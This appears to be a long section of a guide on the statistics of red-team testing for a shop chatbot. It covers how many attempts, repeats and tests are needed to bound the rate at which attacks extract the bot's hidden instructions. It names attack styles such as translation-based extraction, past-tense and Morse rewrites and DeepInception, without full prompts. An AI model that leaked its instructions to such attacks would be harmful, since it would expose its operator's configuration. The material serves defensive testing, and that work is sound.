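
All of this advice concerns what a model usually does with a prompt, which three attempts are fairly good at showing. If a test gives the same result 80% of the time, the majority of three attempts will match that result about 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a single attempt. This is useful for finding attacks that work reliably.

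The shop can lose a secret only once, so the most common result across runs is the wrong thing to measure. If a request gets two full compliances and three refusals, its majority label is "refusal", and each compliance counts as a disagreement with the reference, even though those two compliances are what a security tester is looking for.

A test with a p of 5% shows no leak in a single attempt 95% of the time, in three attempts 86% of the time (0.95³), and in five attempts 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Even ten attempts, which Larsen recommends for deployment decisions, miss the weakness 60% of the time. A majority vote over three attempts does worse, because it needs at least two leaks and so records the test as a refusal more than 99% of the time. Adding attempts to the majority vote makes this wrong result even more likely.

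Three attempts per test are more useful across a whole suite. If each of 100 attacks has a 5% chance of succeeding on any attempt, about 14 would succeed at least once in three attempts, compared with about five in a single attempt. The tester would learn that the chatbot has a problem but would still record a pass on about 86 tests that can break it.

To gauge the danger from persistent attackers, Larsen estimates how many queries they would need. Of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, 454 (about 13%) produced full compliance at least once in 20 answers, and for these the median was two queries. The estimate leaves out the other combinations, so it describes the weaknesses that are easiest to find. A combination with a 5% chance of full compliance per answer would be left out about 36% of the time.

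### What temperature 0 and fixed seeds measure

Temperature 0 helps a developer track down a bug because the chatbot's replies usually vary less from run to run than they do with random sampling. But if the shop's customers use the chatbot at temperature 1, a test at temperature 0 can make it look more or less robust to attack than it is.

Suppose a chatbot has a 95% chance of beginning its reply with "Sorry", which leads to a refusal, and a 5% chance of beginning with "Voici", which leads to a leak. At temperature 0 it will refuse every time, so the test misses the 5% risk. Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic tests systematically underestimate rare failures for this reason. If the chances were 40% for "Sorry" and 60% for "Voici", the test at temperature 0 would show a leak every time and overstate the risk.

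A test at temperature 0 doesn't even reliably show the most common result. Suppose the chatbot's first word has a 40% chance of being "Sorry", 30% "Voici" and 30% "Bonjour", and both French openings lead to a leak. Customers would get a leak 60% of the time, but at temperature 0 the chatbot would always choose "Sorry" and refuse.

A fixed seed keeps the temperature that customers use, so the first attempt is a fair draw from the real system. But if everything else stays the same, each later attempt repeats that draw, and a hundred attempts give about as much information as one. The tester needs a fresh seed for each attempt, as customers would get.

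Rerunning an attack with the same seed is also a poor way to check whether an edit has removed a weakness. Any change to the hidden instructions slightly alters the probabilities, so the same random number can select a different word. A leak may disappear after someone corrects a spelling mistake, even though the risk to customers hasn't changed.

Testers may not be able to make a model's answers repeatable. In its documentation, OpenAI promises only a best effort to return the same result for the same seed, and Microsoft warns that answers can still vary when both the seed and the system fingerprint match. According to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, OpenAI has marked the seed setting as deprecated in one interface and doesn't offer it in another. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept a temperature setting.

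Saved conversations remove much of the need for exact reproduction. If the chatbot has printed its hidden instructions once, the transcript shows that it can, whether or not the attack works again. When a result does need to be reproduced, Joshi and colleagues propose a looser standard than identical text. Under this standard, which they call distributional reproducibility, repeated runs should give similar frequencies of each outcome. If the French-translation attack has a 5% chance of working on each attempt, one run of 100 attempts might find three leaks and the next seven, and both results would be consistent with the same chatbot.

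## What a small sample with few or no failures shows

If the French-translation attack works 5% of the time, a run of 100 attempts will usually find a few leaks, but a run of 40 will find none about 13% of the time. The shop would then have a clean test report even though its chatbot leaks. The shop counts a successful attack as a failure and an attempt that the chatbot withstands as a pass. A run with no failures limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

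### The bound when every attempt passes

Suppose the shop runs the 40 default prompts of Microsoft's agent once each, and all 40 pass. The failure rate could still be 1%, because a chatbot with that rate passes 40 attempts in a row 67% of the time (0.99^40). A rate of 5% would produce a clean run 13% of the time, and a rate of 10% only 1.5% of the time. By convention, testers draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean run exactly 5% of the time. For m independent attempts, that rate, U, satisfies

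(1 - U)^m = 0.05, so U = 1 - 0.05^(1/m)

For 40 attempts, U is 7.2%. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly -3, so U is close to 3/m unless m is very small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

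| Attempts, all passed | 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Chance of seeing a 1% failure at least once | Chance of seeing a 0.1% failure at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% | 33% | 4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 63% | 10% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 95% | 26% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | 99.5% | 41% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% | almost 100% | 95% |

When the attempts come from 40 different tests, the bound applies to the average of their failure rates, and the rate for a single test can be much higher. If the model fails one test half the time and never fails the other 39, the average is 1.25%, and half of such runs will show no failures.

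A whole conversation counts as one attempt, so forty ten-turn conversations without a leak also give a bound of 7.2%. Entering 400 messages in the formula would give 0.7%. Kaur (2026) warns against this mistake in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

The 95% describes the method. If many testers each ran a fixed number of attempts and calculated a bound, at least 95% of the bounds would be above the true rate. This doesn't mean this particular chatbot has a 95% chance of a failure rate below 7.2%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same formula for software that detects AI-written text, makes this point and adds that the sample size has to be fixed in advance. A tester who decides when to stop based on the results needs a different method.

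A tester can easily break that rule by accident. Suppose the chatbot fails 10% of the time and the shop runs the 40-prompt scan after each of 50 edits in a month, none of which changes this rate. Each scan has a 1.5% chance of finding no failures, so the chance of at least one such scan during the month is about 52%. If the shop reports only that scan, it will claim an upper bound of 7.2% when the actual failure rate is 10%.

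### How often a run finds a rare failure

Before a run, it is more useful to ask how likely the run is to find a weakness of a given size. The chance of seeing at least one failure in m attempts is 1 - (1 - p)^m, where p is the failure rate per attempt. A quick scan of 40 attempts has only a 33% chance of finding a weakness with a 1% failure rate. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 attempts. It also takes 299 passes with no failures to put a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, because both figures come from the same equation.

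Kaur applies this calculation to eight public test collections. Seven have at least 299 prompts, so a clean result would be good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, provided the prompts are independent. The largest has 2,100, which is too few to rule out a rate of 0.1% at the same standard. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, a model that fails 0.1% of the time would get a clean result 59% of the time.

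Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many attempts. At the $0.008 per target call assumed earlier, the 299 one-message attempts needed for a bound of 1% cost about $2.40, the 2,995 for 0.1% cost about $24, and the 29,956 for 0.01% cost about $240. That many attempts are affordable with fixed prompts, but much less so with ten-turn attacks that use an attacker model and a judge. A single failure also raises the cost, because the shop would then need 473 attempts instead of 299 to keep the upper bound at 1%.

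### Why "plus or minus" fails near zero

The margin of error in an opinion poll usually comes from a formula in introductory statistics courses. If a share p̂ of m attempts failed, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 - p̂)/m)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. With no failures, p̂ and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. With one failure in 12 attempts, it runs from -7% to 24%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show both zero-width intervals and intervals with impossible values in results from a 20-question test of how well models use software tools.

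The formula goes wrong because it estimates the uncertainty from the failure rate in the sample. If a run has no failures, the estimated uncertainty is zero. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the shop makes 40 attempts. About 67% of such runs have no failures and give an interval of 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 33% of the time.

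Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to check how often each type of interval contains the true success rate. They drew true rates evenly between 0 and 100% and generated samples of 3, 10, 30 and 100 results. Even with 100 results, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. This average understates the error for rates near zero, because most of the simulated rates were far from zero, and the formula works best there. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which uses samples of 20, the usual interval contains the true rate 85.1% of the time on average, but almost never at the extremes, such as the near-zero attack success rate of a well-defended chatbot.

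The bootstrap, the resampling method garak uses, has the same problem. If every verdict in a run is a pass, every resample contains only passes. The interval then has zero width, like the formula's, unless garak has measurements of its detector's errors. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals from small samples contained the true value less often than they should.

### Intervals for a handful of failures

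The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, extends the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound to samples with failures. For five failures in 16 attempts, an observed rate of 31%, the interval runs from 11% to 59%. The lower end is 11% because a chatbot with that failure rate would produce five or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is 59% because a chatbot with that rate would produce five or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

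The exact interval allows 2.5% for each end, so its upper end for zero failures is higher than the bound in the table above. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives both versions. For 0 failures in 16 attempts, the one-sided bound is 17%, while the two-sided interval is 0 to 21%. Both are correct, but anyone reporting a result has to state which one they used.

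Wilson's interval keeps the bell curve but calculates the uncertainty from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. For every possible failure rate, it checks whether the observed result would be surprising at that rate, and keeps the rates for which it wouldn't. With k failures, the 95% interval is

(k + 1.92)/(m + 3.84) ± 1.96/(m + 3.84) × √(m × p̂(1 - p̂) + 0.96)

The added constants give the interval a sensible width even when k is zero.

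A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible, the updated distribution after k failures in m trials is Beta(1 + k, 1 + m - k), which statistical software can evaluate directly. The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution, and it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate as long as the prior was reasonable.

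With few or no failures, the choice of prior matters. After 40 passes, the flat prior gives a 95% upper limit of 7.0%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone without prior information, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% and gives about 4.7%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results, and recommend using whatever real information exists. The shop might use last month's results for a similar version of the chatbot.

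Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or the Bayesian one because the exact interval is wider than necessary. According to Thulin, the exact interval is wider than Wilson's by about 1/m on average, where m is the number of attempts, or about six percentage points for 16 attempts. The recommendation is sound for general use, but the exact bound is safer if the shop wants to claim that its chatbot's failure rate is below some limit. For 0 failures in 40 attempts, the one-sided Wilson bound is 6.3%. Yet a chatbot with a failure rate of 6.5% would pass all 40 attempts 6.8% of the time, more than the 5% the method is supposed to allow. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates both the exact and Wilson intervals.

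### What Microsoft's example scan supports

In *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, a Microsoft blog post, Fox (2025) scanned a demonstration chatbot that answers questions about a fictional outdoor shop's products, using several models behind the chatbot. The attack success rate was 0% with GPT-4o mini, 2% with Llama 3.1 8B and 12.5% with Hermes 3 3B, a small model that its makers describe as neutrally aligned. All three models are old, but Fox published the counts for Hermes, so the intervals can be calculated.

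| Category | Successful attacks | Usual formula | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and unfairness | 0 of 16 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 21% | 0 to 19% | 0 to 20% |
| Self-harm | 5 of 16 | 9 to 54% | 11 to 59% | 14 to 56% | 14 to 56% |
| Sexual | 1 of 12 | -7 to 24% | 0 to 38% | 1 to 35% | 2 to 36% |
| Violence | 1 of 12 | -7 to 24% | 0 to 38% | 1 to 35% | 2 to 36% |

The three better methods give similar answers, and all the intervals are wide. The scan doesn't support any ranking of hate, sexual content and violence. If the true rate were 5% in all three, 0 in 16 would occur 44% of the time and exactly 1 in 12 would occur 34% of the time.

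The case that self-harm is different is stronger. The exact intervals for self-harm and hate overlap, between 11% and 21%, but overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal. A better check is to assume that all 56 attacks had the same chance of success. At least five of the seven successes would then fall into a single category about 4% of the time. That is some evidence that the categories differ, but it doesn't establish that self-harm has a higher success rate than each of the others. If self-harm and violence had the same rate, at least five of their six successes would fall in self-harm about 16% of the time.

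Fox calls self-harm by far the most successful category and infers that, if Hermes went through safety training, that training included less material about self-harm. Sixteen attempts are too few to support this. The success rate also rises with the difficulty of the attack, from 2 in 24 easy attacks (8%) to 2 in 16 moderate ones (12.5%) and 3 in 16 difficult ones (19%). This trend could easily be luck, because the exact intervals for the easy and difficult groups, 1 to 27% and 4 to 46%, overlap widely. Fox does recommend a much more comprehensive scan before anyone puts a model into production.

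### Why variants of one prompt count for less

All these intervals assume that the attempts are independent, and in this kind of scan they aren't. Microsoft's agent applies every strategy to the same starting prompts, or seeds, so it may send one seed about making a weapon in plain English, in Morse code and in the past tense. Those versions may succeed or fail together, depending on how weak the chatbot is on that subject.

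Fox doesn't give the number of seeds. All 16 moderate attacks were past-tense rewrites, so the scan probably used about 16 seeds, or around four per category. If so, the five self-harm successes might come from only two seeds. Two weak seeds out of 16 would fall in the same category by chance one time in five, so the evidence that self-harm is a weak category is weaker than the 4% suggests.

Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect,

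1 + (v - 1) × ρ

where v is the number of variants per seed and ρ (rho) measures how alike the verdicts within a seed are. If variants of one seed are no more alike than prompts from different seeds, ρ is 0. If they always get the same verdict, ρ is 1. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would carry about the same information.

For example, if the shop runs Microsoft's agent with 40 seeds in six versions each, or 240 prompts, and finds no failures, the formula for independent attempts gives a bound of 1.2%. With a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.5, so the run is equivalent to about 160 independent attempts and the bound rises to 1.9%. With a ρ of 1, the run is equivalent to only 40 attempts and the bound is 7.2%, the same as for the plain prompts alone. Kaur warns that using a reduced sample size in the exact formula gives only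 a rough guide, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from seed to seed.

The value of ρ can differ widely between test collections. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a value of about 0.74 for a set of school maths problems in which each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. When 100 problems were drawn from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time. For programming tasks grouped by software project, ρ was typically about 0.03, and drawing several tasks from the same project made the results much less unreliable than it did for the maths problems.

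Neither collection contains attacks, so these values only show how wide the range can be. The shop needs its own estimate, but a run with no failures can't provide one because it can't show whether failures cluster by seed. Earlier runs that found failures can provide that estimate. Qiu found that estimates from separate data could correct the intervals for average scores well, even when a test drew on very few sources.

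Repeats of the same prompt form a cluster too. Kaur's example is Anthropic's published results for Claude 2, a model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per prompt is therefore 4 in 328, with an exact interval of 0.33 to 3.09%. The rate per answer can't be calculated, because the published results don't include the number of answers that failed. Dividing the four prompts by all 1,640 answers gives 0.24%, which is meaningless because one of those prompts produced harmful text in about half of its answers.

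### One failure compared with none

One confirmed leak proves that a weakness exists, however many tests the model passes afterward. A run of passes, whether 40 or 40,000, lowers the highest plausible leak rate but can't prove that no weakness exists.

A single failure still gives only a rough estimate of how often the weakness appears. One leak in 40 attempts gives an exact interval from under 0.1% to 13%. To find out whether the leak was a fluke or a reliable exploit, the shop has to repeat that test.

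Kaur argues that on questions about rates, a run with no failures can be stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, and makes 520 independent attempts. A 1% rate should produce about five failures, so seeing none would favour the lower rate by a factor of about 14, and seeing only one would favour it by a factor of about 7. Kaur's comparison is therefore correct, but in this case even a single failure is fairly good evidence for the lower rate.

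The pattern changes for rarer failures. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run of 520 favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, while one failure favours the higher rate by about 1.5. Neither result is strong evidence. The failure would still be more useful to the shop, because its transcript shows what to fix.

### From a rate to a number of leaks

A bound is easier to understand as a number of events. If 200 people a month try to extract the garden shop's instructions, each with one message, and the failure rate is at most 7.2%, the shop should expect at most about 14 leaks a month. After 2,995 passes with no failures, the bound would be 0.1%, which is at most 0.2 leaks a month, or about one every five months. The shop has to multiply the bound by the number of attacks, not the number of conversations. Multiplying 7.2% by all 5,000 monthly conversations would give 360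 leaks, which is far too high because nearly all of those customers are asking ordinary questions.

The figure of 14 is also an upper bound, not a forecast. Winkler and colleagues warn that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people base later decisions on them. With a flat prior, the average estimate of the leak rate after 40 passes is 2.4%, or about five leaks a month. A shop that planned for 14 might pay for a filter it doesn't need, or reject a chatbot that is better than the alternative.

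Both calculations assume that real attacks resemble the tests, with the same mix of easy and hard ones. Without an assumption of this kind, as Kaur shows, a clean test places no upper limit on failures in real use. Suppose one wording in a hundred always works and the others never do. A test of forty randomly chosen wordings will miss all the working ones 67% of the time, and the average failure rate of 1% is well below the 7.2% bound. The shop can expect two leaks a month if the 200 attackers also choose their wordings at random, but it will have 200 if someone posts a working one on a forum and they all copy it.

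## Dividing a budget between more tests and more repeats

The garden shop should divide 1,000 attempts between tests and repeats according to what it wants to know. If it wants the average success rate of attacks of this kind, it should try 1,000 different ones once each, because a repeat adds information only about an attack the shop has already tried.

### Why new tests make the average more precise

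The average success rate in a run is uncertain partly because the shop could have picked other tests, some stronger and some weaker. It is also uncertain because each test gets only a few attempts, so luck affects the verdicts. Repeating each test more times reduces the uncertainty from luck, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tests.

Suppose the shop picks tests at random from a large supply. Each test has its own per-attempt success probability, p, and the variance of p from test to test is B, the between-test variance. For a test with a given p, the share of successes in n attempts has a variance of p(1 - p)/n. The average of p(1 - p) over the whole supply is W, the within-test variance. The two sources add up, so the success share of one randomly chosen test has a variance of B + W/n. Averaging K such tests divides this by K:

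variance of the mean = B/K + W/(K × n)

A fixed budget fixes the total number of attempts, K × n, so the second term stays the same however the shop divides its calls. The first term shrinks as the number of tests grows. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean.

For example, a supply of tests might have a mean p of 9.1%, a between-test variance of 0.0153 and a within-test variance of 0.0673. A mixture would produce figures like these if about 30% of its tests worked less than 1% of the time and about 8% worked more than 30% of the time.

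| Tests × repeats | B/K | W/(K × n) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.000015 | 0.000067 | 0.9 points |
| 200 × 5 | 0.000077 | 0.000067 | 1.2 points |
| 100 × 10 | 0.000153 | 0.000067 | 1.5 points |
| 10 × 100 | 0.001530 | 0.000067 | 4.0 points |

All four runs use the same budget. In the last one, the shop learns a lot about ten attacks, but their average depends heavily on whether they happen to include a strong one.

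Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of ordinary test scores in the same way and says that adding questions is the simplest way to reduce it. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) advises against repeating questions only to cut noise, because the noise averages out as the number of questions grows. It recommends using at least three phrasings of each question instead.

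### When a new test costs more than a repeat

This advice assumes that new tests are available and free. In practice someone has to write each test, or pay a model to write it, and check that it aims at the forbidden outcome. If preparing a test costs c₁ and one attempt costs c₂, the run costs K × (c₁ + n × c₂). On a fixed budget, the variance of the mean is then proportional to

(B + W/n) × (c₁ + n × c₂)

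Multiplied out, this has one term that grows with n, which is B × c₂ × n, and one that shrinks, which is W × c₁/n. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of repeats is

n = √((c₁/c₂) × (W/B))

In the example, W/B is 4.4. If an attacker model writes each test for $0.010 and an attempt costs $0.008, the formula gives 2.3, so the shop should run each test twice. If an employee spends a dollar's worth of time on each test instead, the formula gives 23 attempts per test. A ten-turn attack costs about $0.30 per attempt at the prices assumed earlier, so the shop should run each of the employee's tests only about four times. When new tests cost nothing, the formula gives zero, so in practice the shop should run each test once.

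The shop doesn't need to hit the optimum exactly. If each test costs $1 and each attempt costs $0.008, the optimum is 23 attempts per test. Using 10 makes the standard error 5% larger and using 50 makes it 4% larger, but using only one nearly doubles it.

The ratio W/B matters more, and it can be much lower than 4.4. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the prompt. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repeats could remove little random variation. Their ratio was about 0.28, so under the formula more than one run is worthwhile only when a new problem costs over 3.5 times as much as a run.

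Even unlimited repeats of the same problems would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. In the garden shop's example, unlimited repeats of the same tests would narrow the interval by 57%, because many of the attacks work only occasionally. Zhou and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3 and caution that their figures may not hold at higher temperatures.

### Measuring the split with a pilot

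One attempt per test isn't enough to estimate B and W separately. It gives only their sum, which always equals mean × (1 - mean), or about 0.083 in the example. Two sets of tests can therefore have the same average but different B and W. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question more consistently from run to run, but the table questions differed more from one another. New questions would therefore help more with the tables, and repeats more with the fallacies.

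Two attempts per test are enough to estimate B and W separately, so garak's recommended minimum of two generations is just sufficient. The two verdicts on a test disagree with probability 2p(1 - p), so half the share of tests with a disagreement estimates W. If the shop runs 100 tests twice and 13 of them produce one leak and one refusal, W is about 0.065. Subtracting that from mean × (1 - mean) gives B. A pilot of 100 tests gives only a rough estimate, because with the W in the example, the number of disagreements would usually fall between 7 and 20.

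Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs per problem, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. This approach also suits the garden shop if it can generate tests cheaply.

### When repeats are necessary

Some testers can't get new tests. If they have only 100, one attempt at each gives a standard error of 2.9 points, five attempts give 1.7 and ten give 1.5. Further attempts help little, because even unlimited repeats would leave a standard error of 1.2 points.

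These figures apply if the 100 tests are a sample from a larger supply. If the shop cares only about these particular tests, for example because they are all the attacks its customers have tried so far, the between-test variance drops out and ten repeats give a standard error of 0.8 points instead of 1.5. NIST calls performance on the given questions benchmark accuracy and performance on the wider universe of similar questions generalized accuracy. The same data can support a claim that one version beats another on the benchmark without supporting the claim that it does so on the wider universe of questions.

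When the pool is fixed but the budget is too small to run all of it, adding untried tests is still better than repeating tests. For K tests drawn at random from a pool of N, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the between-test term by (1 - K/N), so the term falls to zero when the run covers the whole pool. With a pool of 1,000 tests, running 200 of them five times gives a standard error of 1.1 points for the pool's average, while running all 1,000 once gives 0.8.

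*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared budgets in a simulation with 200 exam questions. Differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to add questions first, then new wordings of the prompt once all 200 questions were in use. A plan that only added questions stopped improving when the questions ran out.

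A few repeats also help show how far to trust an average that may already be accurate. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 programming tasks with five planned runs each and a budget for only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. If all five runs of every task would agree, one run per task gives the exact average, but without repeats the tester cannot know that they would agree.

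One method runs every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, choosing the repeats before any results are in. If few of the 220 tasks give different results on the second run, the method allows a narrower interval. When tested on recorded results from 16 model configurations, it produced narrower intervals on average than a random selection of 1,100 runs did for 15 of them, with a median reduction of 31%.

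The shop must repeat each test if it wants a verdict on each one. According to the exact interval, one leak in one attempt is compatible with any leak probability p from 2.5% to 100%. Five leaks in ten attempts narrow the range to between 19% and 81%, and fifty in a hundred narrow it to between 40% and 60%. A developer deciding which of two weaknesses to fix first may need a hundred attempts at each.

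Measuring ASR@N also requires repeats, because the average success rate doesn't determine it. The tester has to make N attempts per test, or make fewer and extrapolate from how p seems to vary across tests.

### Error bars for repeated tests

A run of 100 tests with ten repeats produces 1,000 verdicts, but putting 1,000 into the formula for a confidence interval understates the uncertainty about the wider supply of attacks. In the example, it gives a standard error of 0.9 points instead of the correct 1.5. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all 495 runs of a model on 99 problems made its interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for those 99. With corrected intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking were too close to separate.

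The simplest correction is to work out the success share of each test and treat each share as one observation. If all tests have the same number of repeats, the standard error is

√(sum of squared distances between the shares and their mean / (K × (K - 1)))

The garden shop's chatbot in the first section leaked in 0%, 100%, 50%, 0% and 25% of the four attempts with each of the five wordings, a mean of 35%. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.70, and dividing by 5 × 4 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 19 percentage points. Pooling the twenty verdicts would give 11. Five tests are too few for a reliable interval either way, but the pooled figure greatly overstates the precision.

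Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which extend this idea to groups of any size. Each pair of verdicts in a group adds to the variance when both lie on the same side of the mean. For DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. For MGSM, which repeats the same maths questions in many languages, it was almost twice as large. An adversarial suite that translates each attack into several languages may have the same problem. If the tool also rewrites each seed prompt in several ways, the group should contain all the versions of that seed and all their repeats.

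The bootstrap can do the same job without a formula, as long as it resamples whole tests rather than single verdicts. In a 2026 post on its engineering blog, the job-search company Indeed compared several ways of resampling, using a simulated classifier with 70% accuracy on 200 inputs and up to five runs of each. The method that worked best draws inputs at random and keeps all the runs of each one. Its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy in 95% of simulations.

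Three plausible alternatives did worse. Drawing an input and then only one of its five runs gave intervals that always contained the true accuracy but were more than twice as wide. Drawing inputs and then redrawing the runs within each input also made the intervals too wide. With five runs per input, taking each input's majority verdict gave intervals that never contained the true accuracy, because the majority verdict is right more often than a single run and its accuracy is therefore a different quantity.

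If nothing leaks, neither method helps, and the shop needs the zero-failure bound. NIST also describes a regression approach, the generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty. In tests of 22 models on three benchmarks, its intervals were narrower than those from simple averages, but they depend on further assumptions about how difficulty is distributed.

### Comparing two versions

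Detecting a change takes far more tests than most quick runs contain. Suppose an edit to the hidden instructions raises the leak rate from 5% to 10%. The chance that a comparison detects a real difference of a given size is its power, and testers commonly aim for 80% with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each version gets its own tests, with one attempt each, the number needed per version is approximately

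7.85 × (p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂))/(p₂ - p₁)²

For leak rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 432 tests per version, and a slightly more careful version of it gives 435. Scanning each version with only 40 prompts would produce about two leaks and four, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,200 tests per version.

Running the same tests on both versions can reduce these numbers, because a hard test is usually hard for both. Suppose the shop runs 200 tests once on each version. Seven leak on both, three only on the old version and 12 only on the new one, so the rates are 5% and 9.5%. If the shop treats the two runs as unrelated, a difference this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Tests with the same verdict on both versions don't show which is worse, so the shop can compare the versions on the other 15 alone. A split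 at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only 3.5% of the time if neither version were worse.

Miller gives a formula for planning such a comparison. It replaces the sum in the numerator above with

variance of the change in p + W₁/n + W₂/n

where W₁ and W₂ are the within-test variances of the two versions. Suppose the edit doubles p for every test, and that the old version's p has a between-test variance of 0.005. With one attempt per test, the shop then needs 369 shared tests instead of 432 separate ones. With five attempts it needs only 87 tests, although the number of calls per version rises to 435. Repeats are a good choice here if the shop has only about 90 tests, and a poor one if it can easily get 369.

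Repeats can be more useful for comparing two models than for scoring one, because giving both models the same tests cancels much of the variance between tests but not the luck in each answer. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this luck was typically the larger part of the remaining noise. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions, the smallest detectable difference between two typical models was about 11 percentage points with separate analysis and one answer per question. Pairing the results by question reduced it to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per question reduced it to between 2 and 4.

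How much repeats help depends on the system being tested. In a comparison of step-by-step and direct answers to maths questions, doing five runs instead of one cut the width of the uncertainty interval by more than half for Qwen 3 8B but by only 3% for Gemma 3 12B, where the advantage of step-by-step answers was stable from run to run.

Pairing works best with fixed prompts. With an adaptive attack, the two runs share only the goal and the method, so pairing will probably save less.

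A fair comparison gives each attack the same number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna, an older open-weight model. A rewriting attack was allowed 25 answers per goal, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, got one. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points. When both attacks were limited to five answers, rewriting trailed by 50 points. That limit also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so we can't tell how much of the reversal came from the number of answers.

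Official guidance supports this kind of planning but doesn't yet cover attacks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends starting with a small trial and choosing the number of test items by power analysis where possible, but it explicitly excludes red-team testing. It builds on a NIST draft about automated benchmarks, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* put out for comment in January 2026. Red teams can still use the variance formulas, which apply to any 0-or-1 verdict. However, the approximations behind the power formula become unreliable when there are only a handful of leaks.

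### Release gates that block unchanged versions

A release gate is an automatic check that a new version must pass before it goes live. If the garden shop's gate blocked every version that leaked in even one test, it would often raise false alarms. Suppose the gate has 40 tests and the chatbot has a 1% chance of leaking in each. As with the 40-attempt scan earlier, the chance of at least one leak is 33%, so the gate would block an unchanged chatbot in about a third of its runs. With 50 edits a month, it would block about 17 of them even if no edit had any effect.

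Developers soon learn to rerun a failed test. Many teams have a formal retry rule for this, and its details matter a great deal. The table shows how often each of four rules blocks three chatbots.

| Rule | 40 tests at 1% | 40 tests at 10% | One test at 20%, the rest at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on any leak | 33% | 99% | 20% |
| Rerun the whole suite once, block if it leaks again | 11% | 97% | 4% |
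| Retry a leaking test once, block if it leaks again | 0.4% | 33% | 4% |
| Retry a leaking test ten times, block on any further leak | 4% | 93% | 18% |

Retrying a leaking test once nearly eliminates the unwanted blocks, but in two runs out of three it also passes a chatbot that leaks 10% of the time on every test. The rule makes sense for ordinary software, where a test that fails and then passes often points to a fault in the testing equipment, but a chatbot that leaks and then refuses has still leaked. Ten retries keep most of the gate's ability to catch the worse chatbots.

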